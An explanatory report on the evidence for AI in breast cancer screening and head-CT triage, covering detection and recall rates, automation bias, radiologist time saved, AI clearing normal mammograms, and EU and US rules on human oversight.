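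After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. Much of the difference in detection depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The 119 radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI viewer, and some used it to read those tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Their results held up in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

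The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and the radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Topff's system for chest X-rays raised about 150 flags per confirmed miss. The researchers write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

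PRAIM also recorded how many cancers radiologists found among examinations the AI had tagged as normal, which few studies have done. The software analysed the comparison group's mammograms too, but the radiologists reading them did not see its results.

| Examinations the AI tagged as normal | Tag shown to at least one reader | Tag hidden from both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
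| Sent to the consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists who could not see the tag found almost twice as many cancers per 10,000 examinations as those who could. This is consistent with automation bias, but the numbers are small and the difference is only borderline significant. The groups were also not randomised, and a radiologist who noticed something odd on a mammogram tagged normal may have moved it to the other viewer. Readers who could see the tag did not send fewer cases to the conference, so the tag had not simply made them more reluctant to flag anything.

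These counts leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Finding those will take two to three years of follow-up. The researchers measured reading times but not fatigue.

### A reader that does not share its opinion

In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI worked as an independent reader at a Swedish screening service. The study used a paired design, in which two radiologists and the AI assessed every woman's mammogram (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists with access to the AI's findings decided whether to recall the woman.

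The researchers could then work out what would have happened with fewer readers. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI as the only initial reader would have found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists (7% fewer to 4% more). Even then, radiologists would have decided which flagged women to recall.

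This arrangement protects the first human reading better than those in MASAI or PRAIM, because a radiologist who cannot see the AI's result cannot be reassured by it. But no radiologist in the study worked as the only human reader. Each knew that a colleague was reading the same mammograms, and might have read more or less carefully alone. The study compared combinations of readers rather than tired and rested readers, so it cannot show whether the AI makes up for a radiologist's fatigue.

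The AI's opinion could still influence the consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate. The radiologists may also have demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman only the AI had flagged, in which case they could have dismissed some real cancers.

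Services that want to keep both human readers can add the AI as a third. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that this led to 24 more cancers detected and 70 more recalls among about 28,800 examinations. The AI flagged roughly 2,600 examinations, or more than 100 for each additional cancer. Adding a third reader saves no reading time, but it cannot lower the number of cancers the two radiologists find, provided they read as carefully as before.

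AI support can also help a radiologist who reads alone. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. The same review pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and obtained a detection ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but it advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. The benefit to a radiologist reading alone does little to show whether the same software can safely replace a second radiologist.

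### Bleeding on head CT

Results from emergency imaging are less encouraging. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, studied 9,954 head CT scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in 2021. Radiologists read 3,716 of them before the hospital started using Aidoc's triage software and 6,238 afterwards. The software sent a pop-up notice when it detected bleeding inside the skull, and a radiologist still read every scan.

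| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Mean time to report when bleeding was present | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity changed significantly. Specificity fell, with false alarms rising from about two to seven per 1,000 scans without bleeding. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, radiologists working alone were also more accurate than the AI working alone, so the software had little room to improve their results. Their sensitivity in the first phase was 98.6%, so they missed only about ten of the 735 scans with bleeding.

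The study could easily have overlooked misses caused by the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* explains that a panel mainly re-examined scans where the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed. If the AI missed a bleed and the radiologist relied on it, the two would have agreed, and the panel would probably not have re-examined the scan. The reported sensitivity is therefore probably too high, especially in the second phase. Savage and colleagues compared neuroradiologists with emergency radiologists and first scans with follow-up scans, but these comparisons do not show whether the software helped tired radiologists.

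Aidoc objected that the study covered one hospital and an old version of its algorithm. It also argued, reasonably, that the time to a final report is a poor measure of speed, because radiologists often phone in urgent results before they finish the report. The company described the software as a safety net for rare cases, and a study with so few misses could not rule out a small benefit of that kind. The hospital's setup may also have contributed to the poor results, since the notices appeared in a separate window instead of in the reading list.

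### How many hours a second reader takes

Reading screening mammograms is a small part of a breast radiologist's job, so the 44% fall in readings in MASAI represents a smaller share of radiologists' total working time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated how much of this time Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two readers of every screening mammogram.

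Norwegian radiologists read 247,122 screening examinations in 2024. Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for each of the two readings, or about 8,200 hours in total. They counted a working year as 180 days of seven hours, so the reading took 6.5 full-time years, or 9% of the work at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one reader would save half of this, about 3.3 years or 4.5% of the total workload. That is less than an hour a week for each of the 95 radiologists who share the reading.

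Even this estimate is generous, because the measured average was 41 seconds per reading, excluding readings of more than ten minutes. At that speed, the saving would be about 2.2 years. Each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so if AI led to more recalls, the extra work could cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues show that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra recalls would take more time than the AI saved. By their assumptions, the break-even recall rate is about 4.8%. Recalls rose much less than that in MASAI and did not rise in PRAIM, so Norway would probably still save time.

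A saving this small is unlikely to make much difference to fatigue by itself, although it might help at a centre that is short of one reader. The share of radiologists' time spent reading screening mammograms also varies, and was 5% at one Norwegian centre and 21% at another. Hovda and colleagues conclude that higher sensitivity may be a better reason to adopt AI than saved time.

### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

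Services could save more of radiologists' time by letting AI clear the lowest-risk examinations without human review. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, argues that software can identify up to 50% of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal. He writes that if people read the rest, the combined accuracy can equal or exceed that of people reading everything. His model predicts that AI of all kinds could reduce radiologists' working hours by 33% within five years (range 14% to 49%). The two largest contributors are clearing examinations and drafting reports. Many of the model's inputs are his own estimates, and he expects strong resistance to letting AI clear examinations.

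The PRAIM researchers recalculated their results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, against 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

The difference between those two detection figures is the 20 cancers radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. They also recalled nearly 1,900 women from this group who turned out not to have cancer. If each examination was read twice, at 39 seconds per reading, the average PRAIM measured for this group, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found. At the higher detection rate of the readers who could not see the tag, it would have taken about 90 hours per cancer. Supporters of clearing can reasonably ask whether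 those hours would do more good elsewhere.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 Norwegian examinations to compare two ways of halving the number of readings. In one, the AI and one radiologist read every mammogram. In the other, the AI cleared the lower-risk half alone and two radiologists read the other half. The second arrangement kept slightly more of the cancers that screening had originally found, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second radiologist is useful on suspicious mammograms, since 23% of the cancers had been spotted by only one of the two original readers.

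The first argument against letting AI clear examinations without a human reading is that no person would get a chance to find the cancers it misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Yao and Chae write "only 2.7%", but if the same share applied to the whole Norwegian programme, it would be about 42 women a year. The AI might make up for these by finding cancers that radiologists now miss, but a retrospective study cannot show how radiologists would have responded to its flags.

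Simulations of this kind also assume that the software will perform as it has in the past, although an update could make it miss more cancers. If radiologists read every mammogram, some of those cancers would show up within days as disagreements with the AI. Otherwise, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A service could detect the problem sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared mammograms, but the sample would need to be large because cancer is so rare after filtering and readers may become less willing to report it.

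MASAI does not settle the dispute over letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. A new trial might not settle it either. If AI clearing caused as many additional interval cancers as the 20 cancers that PRAIM's readers caught, the increase would be about 0.08 per 1,000 women screened. Detecting that increase over MASAI's rate of 1.55 per 1,000 would take roughly four million women in each group. A trial of ordinary size could rule out a large harm but would leave this smaller one uncertain, so the choice depends partly on how many missed cancers a screening service would accept in return for fewer false alarms and more time for other patients.

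Using AI to clear hospital scans would be harder to justify on this evidence. Mistakes are harder to trace in hospital imaging than in screening, and software that finds no bleeding on a head CT has not checked for a fracture or a tumour. Langlotz assumes that AI could clear only 3% of examinations other than mammograms and ordinary X-rays, and calls even that figure speculative.

### What the law requires of the human reader

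The European Union's AI Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

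Knowing about medical AI's weaknesses may not help radiologists much by itself. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about these weaknesses made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that the design of the work matters more. He recommends showing how confident the AI is, making it easy to disagree with, requiring the doctor to confirm its suggestions explicitly, and auditing errors. He writes about blood-cell images rather than radiology, and does not test these measures.

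Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to look at every image. Hovda and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring people to oversee AI decisions in health care, which is partly why they treat replacing one of two readers as the largest saving now available. They add that regulators still need to define oversight, and that the definition might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. A screening service could argue that regular audits and the power to switch the software off are enough, but an opponent could reply that radiologists cannot override results they have not seen.

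The duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

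The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. The FDA authorises each device for a stated use, which can be autonomous. In 2018 it authorised software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic disease without needing a clinician to interpret them. Federal regulations are stricter for mammography, requiring a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram and be named in the report. American clinics therefore cannot leave a mammogram to software alone, and they usually have only one radiologist read it, so there is no second reader to replace. Langlotz assumes that AI could halve the time American radiologists spend on mammograms, which would require a change in those regulations.
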